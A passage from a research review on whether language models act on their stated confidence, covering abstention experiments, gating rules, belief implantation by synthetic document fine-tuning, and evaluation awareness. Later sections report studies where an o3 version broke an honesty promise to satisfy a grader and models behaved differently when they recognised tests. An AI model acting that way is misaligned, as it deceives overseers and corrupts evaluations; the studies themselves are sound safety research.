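Abstention rates barely changed across the range of penalties. Policy consistency, the share of decisions that are best given the stated confidence, was high up to a penalty of 5 but fell abruptly at penalties of 10 and above on the two harder benchmarks. A model that behaved identically at every penalty would produce the same drop, because the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 83% to 91% between those two penalties, and many of the stated confidences are in or just below that range. The drop therefore need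 not be the shift into unstable behaviour that Wang and colleagues describe.

Stated confidence did not change either. Wang and colleagues criticise this in their abstract, saying that the models' confidence is not cost-aware, but they call it desirable in their appendix. The appendix is right, because the chance that an answer is correct does not depend on the penalty for a mistake.

Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding, and to abstain if it was too low, barely changed abstention, regret or policy consistency.

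Finally, they calculated how each model would have scored if a simple rule had released its answer only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised utility, own decisions | Normalised utility, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
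| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved the score of all ten models. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on the estimate.

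### Did the models know?

On Humanity's Last Exam, the evidence that the models could identify their likely errors is weaker than the last column suggests. Every score in that column is below 0, as are those of the four models not shown, so all ten would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The rule could have produced most of its gains just by reducing the number of answers given, even if the confidence it used was uninformative. The large calibration errors noted in the first section are also hard to reconcile with such an ability. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, but perhaps 7% of its answers were correct.

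Badly calibrated confidence can still rank answers usefully. Wang and colleagues measured this separately by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, this average would be about the same as the model's overall accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash the average was 0.53, while its overall accuracy was roughly 0.39 (its average confidence minus its ECE, assuming it was overconfident at every level). For DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, the figures were about 0.43 and 0.29. Both models' confidence was therefore informative despite being badly calibrated. For GPT-4.1-mini the figures were 0.05 and 0.07, so its confidence, also badly calibrated, seems to have been useless for ranking.

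GPQA Diamond provides better evidence for the conclusion, because most of the models were reasonably calibrated there. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash had fairly accurate estimates but acted against them. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated 86% confidence on average, with an ECE of 0.09. By its own confidence figures it should usually have abstained, but only 16% of its decisions were the best ones. Following the rule would have raised its score from −0.181 to 0.007, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.063 to 0.007.

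On GSM8K, ignoring stated confidence did much less harm. At penalties of 10 or more, the rule would have raised nine of the ten models' scores, but by at most 0.019 (GPT-5-mini, from 0.003 to 0.022). The exception, GPT-5-nano, stated 81% confidence on average but was right about 97% of the time, and only 2% of its decisions agreed with its confidence. The rule would have lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002 by withholding answers that were nearly all correct.

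### Did they fail to use it?

RiskEval varies the penalty, but a model could ignore the penalty and still use its confidence, by abstaining on the questions where its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. In the equation from the first section, the log-odds of acting are a + b × the log-odds of the belief. A change in the penalty should change a, while b measures how much the action depends on confidence. An abstention rate that stays flat as the penalty changes suggests that a stays the same.

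GPT-5-nano may have done something like this. At high penalties on GPQA, the rule required abstaining on essentially every question, but the model's decisions matched the rule 0.5% of the time, so it must have answered almost everything. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, the rule again required abstaining on nearly every question, but the match was 19%, which suggests that the model abstained on about a fifth of them. Wang and colleagues' statement that models almost never abstain therefore seems too strong for this model.

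Kumaran and colleagues provide more direct evidence, and in their four models reports and decisions were connected. Verbal confidence predicted abstention even after they accounted for log-probability confidence, and log-probability confidence predicted it even after they accounted for verbal confidence. RiskEval shows, more narrowly, that models do not adjust their decisions to the stakes.

Two features of the experiment could have exaggerated even that. Both versions of the prompt asked the model for its best answer, which it might have taken as an instruction to answer. The study also relied on the models' stated confidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some internal estimate might fit the models' decisions better.

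### Tests on other models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran a related test on stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) using 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a mistake and partial credit t for abstaining. This creates the same incentive as deducting points for mistakes, so with t = 0.75 the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

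In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that all four models abstained more often as t rose, whereas the rates in RiskEval were flat. This may be because stronger models respond more to the stakes, but the questions and wording also differed. At t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. These models also date from 2025, so the results may not describe the best models of late 2026.

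Moon's own experiment is close to a replication of RiskEval on smaller open models. In the main set, Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets. Moon stated the threshold outright in every prompt. In half of the prompts compared here, Moon added one line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

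| Stated threshold | Without the extra line | With the extra line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

Adding one line about the format of the reply changed abstention rates enormously, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Equivalent wordings of the scoring rule also produced quite different abstention rates. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is weighing its confidence against the stakes. An evaluation that used only the prompt with the extra line would have found the models very cautious, even though they looked reckless without it.

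The flat rate in the right-hand column can be rational, because a model that gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance should abstain at all three thresholds. OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and got only 32% of them right when made to answer. The left-hand column is harder to justify, because abstention fell as the threshold rose. On average, the models declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed belief about the answer.

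Moon then tested whether the models could compare a probability with a threshold. Moon showed each model one of its own answers, the probability that the answer was correct and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182.

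Two slightly larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 respectively. But when they judged their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, although both had plenty of room to abstain more. So even models that can apply a threshold to a probability they are given may not apply it to their own probability estimates.

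### Applying the rule outside the model

The most direct remedy is to use a gate like the one described in the first section, where a line of code, rather than the model, uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. The rule in the last column of the RiskEval table works this way. It doesn't change how accurate the stated confidence is.

The results therefore depend on how good the confidence figure is. Moon applied such a rule to the probability the models gave to "true" when asked whether their answer was correct, after recalibrating it on questions with known answers. With 1 point for a correct answer and t for abstaining, the rule beat always abstaining by 0.092 points per question at t = 0.5, by 0.012 at 0.75 and by 0.001 at 0.9. Perfect selection would have beaten it by 0.237, 0.119 and 0.047. Without recalibration, the rule scored 0.650 at t = 0.75, less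 than the 0.75 from always abstaining.

Recalibration may not carry over to new questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and used the rule on PopQA, which has many obscure questions, the rule released 29% of the answers at t = 0.75 and again scored worse than always abstaining. The rule was merely too cautious when recalibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA.

An operator can also train a better source of confidence. Terven and colleagues generated 8,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, marked each one right or wrong, and trained an add-on to the model, called a selector, to predict the mark from the question and answer. On new TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector released 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a rule applied to the original model's recalibrated confidence. Of the released answers, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the recalibrated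 confidence. The selector improved the estimate, and an external rule ensured that the estimate determined whether an answer was released. On questions from another dataset, NQ-Open, the selector still did worse than always abstaining.

### Payoffs and norms in the prompt

Some operators prefer to let the model decide whether to answer, and to improve its prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) use one prompt to request a confidence score, announce the payoffs and give the model five short principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which is when p is above 70%.

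After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess so they could check whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers. They subtracted the share of correct answers it withheld from the share of wrong answers it withheld. A model that abstains indiscriminately scores 0, and one that withholds every wrong answer and no correct ones scores 1.

The table gives this targeting score on PopQA. For comparison, the researchers also released the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest stated confidence.

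| Model | Share answered | Targeting, I-CALM | Targeting, ranking by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 0.444 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 0.380 | 0.328 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 0.490 | 0.275 |

Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the ranking method. Most of that comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models, which gained 78%. Gemini gained 16%, and GPT-5 mini lost 8%. For GPT-5 mini, a rule applied to stated confidence worked slightly better than the elaborate prompt.

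I-CALM mainly changes whether the model answers, but it also improved the calibration of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence. The ECE of the answers it released was 0.147, compared with 0.202 for the ranking method. Without the request for confidence, but with the same payoffs and principles, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of questions and its targeting fell to 0.30. Stating a figure may help the model decide which answers to withhold, in which case the prompt would also strengthen the link between stated confidence and action.

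These results don't show that the models followed the payoffs. Under I-CALM, 64.5% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were correct and 35.5% were wrong, so they earned an average of 0.29 points each, when abstaining would have earned 0.4. All three models would have scored higher under the announced payoffs if they had never answered. When GPT-5 mini was simply told to say "I don't know" when uncertain, it answered 29% of questions with 78% accuracy. Under the same scoring, that averages 0.45 points per question, including abstentions, compared with 0.34 for I-CALM.

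GPT-5 mini's decisions followed the incentives only loosely when Zong and colleagues tested it with extreme payoffs, apparently without the five principles. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 70% to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers that the model withheld went from 48% to 47%. This agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points had a much larger effect, with the model withholding 78% of its wrong answers. However, it should have stopped answering altogether, because no answer could earn more than 1 point, and the figures imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

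The large effect of the abstention reward seems to conflict with Moon's results. The threshold in Moon's prompts was also the reward for abstaining, and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything may matter more than how much it earns.

### Training the report

A developer can train a model to report its confidence more accurately. Wang and colleagues cite one proposal of this kind, *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), on training models to reason about their uncertainty. The general idea is to use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely, with a reward that depends on the stated confidence as well as the answer. For example, the reward could be

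c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like the scoring rule that paid the students in Nyarko and Schotter's game, this pays most on average when the model reports its true chance of success.

A reward like this improves the model's stated confidence but does not score abstention, so it gives the model no direct reason to act on that confidence. Suppose training lowered GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam from 91% to about 7%, but the model still answered as often as before. Its calibration would be nearly perfect, but its score would stay at about −0.85. Its normalised regret would rise from 0.06 to more than 0.8, because it would be answering despite much lower confidence. The better confidence reports would still be valuable to an operator who applied an external rule to them.

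Moon tried a simpler method, training models on examples to state the recalibrated probability. It failed on OLMo 3, where two of the three trained versions gave 29% for almost every answer. In a single training run, Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its confidence, and a rule applied to its stated confidence did better than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%.

### Training the decision

The alternative is to reward the decision itself, which has had mixed results. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B to answer or say that it did not know, with larger penalties for mistakes at higher thresholds. They found no consistent gain in 12 training runs across four variants of the method. Each run used only 504 questions, so a larger effort might succeed. Moon also cites Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that a single model trained on many penalties responded only weakly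 to the penalty stated in the prompt. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external rule when the penalty was high. An operator whose penalty for errors never changes might therefore do well to train a model for that penalty alone.

Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples that showed it when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold missing from its training, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It almost never declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one.

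An unrelated change to the prompt could make even this version answer far more often. When Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from 5% to 93%. Training had made the decision to answer depend on the threshold, but only for prompts that looked like those used in training.

### Changing how tests are scored

In their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that the existing benchmarks developers use to compare models need new scoring. They say new tests for false answers will not be enough while the dominant benchmarks continue to penalise admissions of uncertainty. The 2026 paper develops this proposal into what they call open rubrics, in which each question states the penalty for a mistake or the credit for abstaining.

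Kalai and colleagues use SimpleQA results to show how scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer mistakes because it often abstains, but o4-mini looks better because its accuracy is slightly higher. They report that GPT-5-mini scores higher under open rubrics.

They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With this method, all four of their frontier models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it, while one whose benchmark penalised mistakes would have reason to adopt it.

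New scoring changes nothing in an existing model. It gives developers a reason to improve the action, by whatever means they choose, and it rewards the link to stakes only if the same test states several different penalties. It does not reward accurate reports, since a model can abstain on the right questions while stating 95% confidence on all the others. (Kalai and colleagues' score deducts the same amount for a mistake whatever confidence the model stated.)

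*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two benchmarks, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, that already account for abstention. It warns that a system that never answers could rank first on such benchmarks, as it would have on Humanity's Last Exam under RiskEval's high penalties. It therefore recommends publishing the abstention rate alongside the score, and separately scoring how accurate the model's stated confidence was on the questions it answered.

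## Changing a claim's support and comparing report with action

Models tend to state lower confidence on hard questions and to abstain from them more often. Difficulty could be affecting the two separately, so this pattern doesn't prove that the confidence influences the decision. A researcher can learn more by changing the support for a single claim and measuring how much the stated confidence and the action each change. The support can be something the model is shown, such as a document in the prompt, or something it learned in training.

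### Four possible results

Suppose a model plans delivery routes and can send a van over a bridge or on a detour. In some conversations, a researcher asks it how likely the bridge is to be closed. In others, she has it choose a route. She then repeats both kinds of conversation after adding a traffic notice of the bridge's closure to the prompt.

| Stated chance that the bridge is closed | Share of runs with the detour | What the notice changed |
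|---|---|---|
| 20% → 70% | 10% → 90% | Report and action |
| 20% → 70% | 10% → 12% | Report only |
| 20% → 22% | 10% → 90% | Action only |
| 20% → 22% | 10% → 12% | Neither |

Either of the two middle rows could show reasonable behaviour rather than a failure, depending on the decision threshold. If a closed bridge would delay the van by 60 minutes and the detour adds 50, the detour is worthwhile only when the probability of closure is above 83%, so a model whose confidence in a closure rises from 20% to 70% should stay on the bridge route. If the detour adds 12.6 minutes, the threshold is 21%, and a rise from 20% to 22% justifies switching. A mismatch in size between the change in stated confidence and the change in action is therefore evidence of a gap only if the researcher knows roughly where the threshold is.

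The top row does not prove that one belief causes both changes either, since the notice could affect the report and the route separately. The notice might also change more than the claim, for example by making the model more cautious about delays in general. Testing a similar notice about a bridge on another route would help check for this.

### Adding market data to an unpredictable question

In the price-forecast study described in the first section, action seems to have changed with little change in the report. Aggarwal used 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Models made a call 14.8% of the time when the question included two past prices, and 54.0% of the time when it included a full panel of technical indicators (statistics that traders compute from past prices and volumes). The second rate is about 48 points above the rate for the question alone.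 Over the same range, the average distance of the stated probability from 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

Those two averages are hard to compare because the prompt asked for a probability only if the model chose to make a call. The 4.7 comes from about 31 calls and the 7.7 from 257, quite possibly by different models on different questions. Nobody knows what probabilities the models would have given when they declined. Asking for the probability in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did, would have avoided this problem.

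"Making a call" also required little commitment. The prompt let the model give its best probabilistic call, so a reply of 52% counted. When Aggarwal counted only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the share making a call with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the increase therefore came from models giving a number near 50% instead of saying that the outcome was unpredictable. The probabilities were poor forecasts, but with no payoffs in the prompt, it isn't clear that giving them was a serious mistake.

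In a smaller test, models' ratings of their own predictive edge did change with their actions. Aggarwal showed seven models 0, 2, 4 or 7 indicators for the same cryptocurrencies and also asked them to rate their edge. With more indicators, the share making a call rose from 0% to 5.4%, 32.1% and 50.0%, and the average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.1, 9.2 and 14.1. The rating reports on the claim that one can predict the price, and whether to answer depends more on that claim than on the claim that the price will rise. However, the ratings stayed low, and between 15% and 29% of replies left them out. In another test, with six open models, 89% of calls came with a report of almost no edge.

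### Invented data and answerable questions

To test whether the models were responding to real information in the panel, Aggarwal replaced some or all of it with the same asset's figures from another date. He kept the figures consistent with one another so that the models could not detect the change. The experiment covered 24 combinations of asset and date.

| What the models saw | Share that made a call |
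|---|---|
| Short panel, real data | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real data | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators replaced | 38.3% |
| Full panel, everything but the asset's name replaced | 36.8% |

(Aggarwal sometimes calls the short panel "no panel", but it contained recent prices and two indicators.)

He concludes that the models respond to how authoritative the data look, not to the information in them. In the table, true data had no special effect, but even a model that weighed evidence perfectly would have treated the last three panels alike, because it could not tell them apart. A panel from the first experiment tests his conclusion better, because it looked just as professional but belonged to a different company. With that panel, the share making a call fell to 3.5%, below the rate with no data. So the models' responses depended on whether the data were relevant, not only on how the panel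 looked.

The averages also hide large differences between models, and the main effect comes from one developer's models. Three Claude models made a call 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% of the time with the full one, whether the full panel's data were real or entirely replaced. Four models never made a call and three nearly always did, though one of the four mostly returned output that Aggarwal's software could not read.

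Aggarwal also asked questions that the data in the panels could answer, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. Without these controls, a model that declined every question would look perfect. None of the twelve models declined any of the 864 answerable questions, and they made one error in 859 answers, so they could read the panels and were not reluctant to answer in general. But the two kinds of question were easy to tell apart, because the word "will" appeared in every unpredictable question and in none of the answerable ones.

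### Judging first whether a question can be answered

When Aggarwal told the models to classify the question before acting, they labelled the outcome inherently unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel. After giving that label, they made a call in only 4 of 910 cases, which include questions asked without data. Overall, the instruction reduced the share of full-panel cases in which the models made a call from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced that share only to 47.6%.

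Aggarwal takes this to mean that the models already had the right judgement but didn't use it. The instruction may instead have produced the judgement by suggesting that some questions have no knowable answer. His own pilot runs support this explanation, since mentioning that 50 means a coin flip was enough to suppress the effect. A model that has just written that an outcome is unpredictable would also contradict itself by then picking one. The experiment shows that a judgement stated first, in the same reply, can determine what the model does, but it can't show what the model would have judged without being asked.

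Reminding a model of what it knows about itself does not always change how it acts. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own strengths and weaknesses, models with better-than-chance self-knowledge failed to act on it in 56.2% of cases in their weak subjects. Showing them that knowledge while they worked was not enough to fix this, but an external rule reduced the failures by 76%. Aggarwal's result may differ because the models in that study had to write down a judgement about the exact question before them.

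Training can also correct a model's action while leaving its confidence reports poor. Aggarwal trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and it then made no calls on the 40 original questions. But the training answers used only two probabilities, 90% and 10%. When a rigid reply format left the model no room to reason, it stated an average of 84% confidence on answerable questions and got 57% right.

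### Implanting a false fact

A model may discount evidence in its prompt, or follow it as though it were an instruction. Researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning to try to avoid both problems by changing what the model has learned. They choose a false claim and have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim is true. They then train the model they are studying to predict the text of those documents.

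Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in this way, usually one at a time in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model about the claim directly, then gave it tasks where the claim mattered but wasn't mentioned. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. The researchers also tried to argue the model out of the claim and examined its activations.

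The method worked well for plausible claims. The models asserted them, used them in the tasks, and mostly defended them even when told that their training had included something false. Models that had only read the claims in a system prompt also used them in the tasks, but often gave them up when challenged. So using a claim in a task does not show that a model holds it firmly.

Models sometimes asserted a claim without using it, or used one without asserting it. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is an inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated this law, the model correctly identified the law as false. Anyone who saw only this critique would have wrongly concluded that the training had failed.

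The opposite case, in which a model asserts a claim but makes little use of it, occurred when the training documents varied little. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how much they differed. Models trained on paraphrases of a single text asserted the claim about as readily as those trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply it in indirect reasoning and other tasks.

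Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In their early experiments, models reliably stated the implanted belief when asked but often did not bring it up in coding tasks. The researchers treated this as a recall problem and removed two parts of the training recipe that Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning the claim too often. Recall remained low in some tasks. A model that asserts a fact without using it may therefore be failing to retrieve the fact rather than disbelieving it.

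### What the activations add

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes classified most of the claims as true, even when the claim was only in the prompt. Since the prompted models gave up their claims so easily, a positive reading from such a probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the false facts from the true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the facts they detected. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes were picking up on this. *Difficulties with Evaluating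 a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) sensibly concludes from their results that researchers still have to check whether a model believes an implanted fact, using the same methods they would use on a model without such training.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact in a special tag in its prompt. In one example, the tag contains the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a user asks for an itinerary for visiting Canada's capital. The researchers counted a reply as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as the source.

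That distinction matters a great deal for an untrained model. In one test, Qwen3-8B went along with the tagged fact in 30% of its replies, but in most of those it attributed the fact to someone else. Only 8% of its replies used the fact without attribution. After training on documents about 10,000 other facts, unattributed use of new facts on simple questions rose from 9% to 86%. The trained model still gave up its claims under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact.

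Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the source. They point out that this could teach a model to hide the source without believing the fact any more than before. So they also translated activations from the model's middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare in the trained model. The comparison is a little unfair to the original model, because it was processing sentences that the trained model had written, but the results were similar when both models only read the prompt.

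### Implanting opposite beliefs

Implanting a belief can also show how sensitive an action is to it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of documents. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model during training rewards finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

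The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference in log-odds between the two conditions is about 4.2 for the late version and 0.7 for the early one.

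The researchers implanted two conflicting preferences because changing only one had given ambiguous results. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned from the documents that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it. Its behaviour changed because of a belief the researchers had not meant to change. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences prevents this inference.

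The size of the difference still depends on both how firmly each version believed the documents and how strongly it tended to seek reward from the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute the increase to stronger reward-seeking, but the early version might instead have absorbed the documents less well or recalled them less often during the task. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing how confidently the two versions stated the belief when asked.

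### Recognising a test without saying so

Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt partly because a model might realise that it was being tested. This belief, known as evaluation awareness, can affect behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Researchers search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test", and apply probes to its activations to look for unspoken recognition. They can then use activation steering to weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

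Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on several of its models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects of inhibiting these representations in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer simulated conversations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi about that later model, quotes Anthropic's finding that the intervention modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but other evaluations changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports much the same pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. It puts the rate of awareness measured from activations at about 29%.

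Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. They also report that unspoken reasoning about graders became more common in Claude Fable 5 over training, and that steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

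These experiments are good evidence that something a model does not mention can affect what it does. They do not show that its stated confidence would be wrong, because a model can leave a test unmentioned without denying that there is one. If asked directly, it might have put the chance of a test at 90%. To show that steering changes the model's actions but not the probability it reports, a researcher would have to ask for that probability with and without steering.

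It is also uncertain whether the belief about being tested caused the change in behaviour. Anthropic offers another explanation for the Opus 4.6 result. Wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, so weakening that process would make it more compliant with real users too. thezvi adds that the steering reduced spoken awareness without much effect on unspoken awareness. If so, the model kept much of its recognition of the test, and the change in behaviour is hard to attribute to losing it.

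Steering can also be imprecise. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that vectors linked to sycophancy raised measured evaluation awareness in the open model GPT-OSS-20b about as much as vectors linked to scheming. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did find a causal link between the internal signal and the words, as steering towards the signal made two Olmo3 models and Qwen3-8B mention testing more often, by amounts that varied between models. But some combinations of steering strength and layer made Qwen3-32B return empty replies, so strong steering may change behaviour simply by damaging the model.

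A weak effect is equally hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to produce a particular marker when its prompt resembles an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while steering vectors had less effect. Telling the model that it was in deployment also had less effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The vectors could not fully control the behaviour even in a model built to display it, so the modest changes that Anthropic found may understate how much recognising a test affects its models.

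## Whether one belief lies behind both report and action

If a model states 30% confidence in a claim but acts as though the figure were 60%, it may have misreported its belief, or it may have believed 30% and decided badly. It may also have had no single belief behind both the statement and the action. Averaging several reports would help if the model had misreported its belief, but not if it reports from one internal state and acts from another.

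### Four explanations of a mismatch

The mildest explanation is that the model has a single degree of belief in a claim, which guides its decisions, but the number it states only approximates that belief. Some imprecision of this kind almost certainly occurs, since models often use only a few round numbers, and their answers about the same patient in the diagnosis experiments varied by around 10 percentage points.

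The model could instead report its confidence accurately but use a poor rule for deciding when that confidence is high enough to act on. The penalty experiments support this explanation best, because the models' answer rate changed little as the penalty for a mistake rose from 0.1 points to 100. Moon's small models also mostly failed to apply a threshold, even when the prompt gave them the probability to compare with it.

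A model's reports and actions could also depend on separate internal states. These states would usually agree because the model formed both from the same training data, but further training could change one without changing the other. The model that used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but called that law false when checking a text, seems to fit this description.

A gap between the two states need not be a defect. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) distinguishes a credal level, where an agent holds beliefs, from a pignistic level, where it uses them to make decisions. In his example, a witness who is 70% reliable says that a killer was male, which justifies a belief of 0.7 that he was. The remaining 0.3 supports neither sex, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing about the killer. The belief that the killer was female is therefore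 zero. But a bettor needs probabilities that sum to one, and splitting the 0.3 equally gives a probability of 0.85 that the killer was male.

An agent of this kind could state 70% and reasonably bet as though the figure were 85%. If the evidence had instead given 0.7 to one possibility and 0.3 to the other, leaving nothing uncommitted, the agent would still state 70% but would bet at 70%. To predict its bets, an observer would also need to know how much belief the evidence leaves uncommitted.

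The most sceptical explanation is that the model has no stable belief about a claim and writes whatever suits the prompt, so different prompts about the same claim produce different answers. The prompt can have a large effect. In Moon's results, adding one line about the format of the reply raised abstention from around 20% to over 90%.

These explanations predict different patterns when a researcher asks a model many questions about each of many cases.

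| Explanation | How well reports predict decisions | What else the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| One belief, reported imperfectly | Moderately from one report, well from several | One number inferred from many responses predicts all of them |
| One belief, poor decision rule | Well, even from one report | The model starts to act at the wrong probability, or at the same one whatever the payoffs |
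| Separate states | Less well than other decisions do | A second number improves the predictions |
| No stable belief | Hardly at all | Rewording a question changes which cases the model rates as likelier |

A model may of course combine several of these faults, and a weak model may well have all of them.

### What it takes to have a belief

Some philosophers hold a view called interpretationism, which Smolin and Wilder take from a 2025 paper by Goldstein and Lederman. It says that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. An interpretationist would therefore say that one belief lies behind a model's report and its action if a single number for its confidence predicts both. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that this view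 does not require consciousness or intelligence and allows very simple creatures to have beliefs. Even a short program that calculated a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and answered every question from that figure, might well have beliefs on this view.

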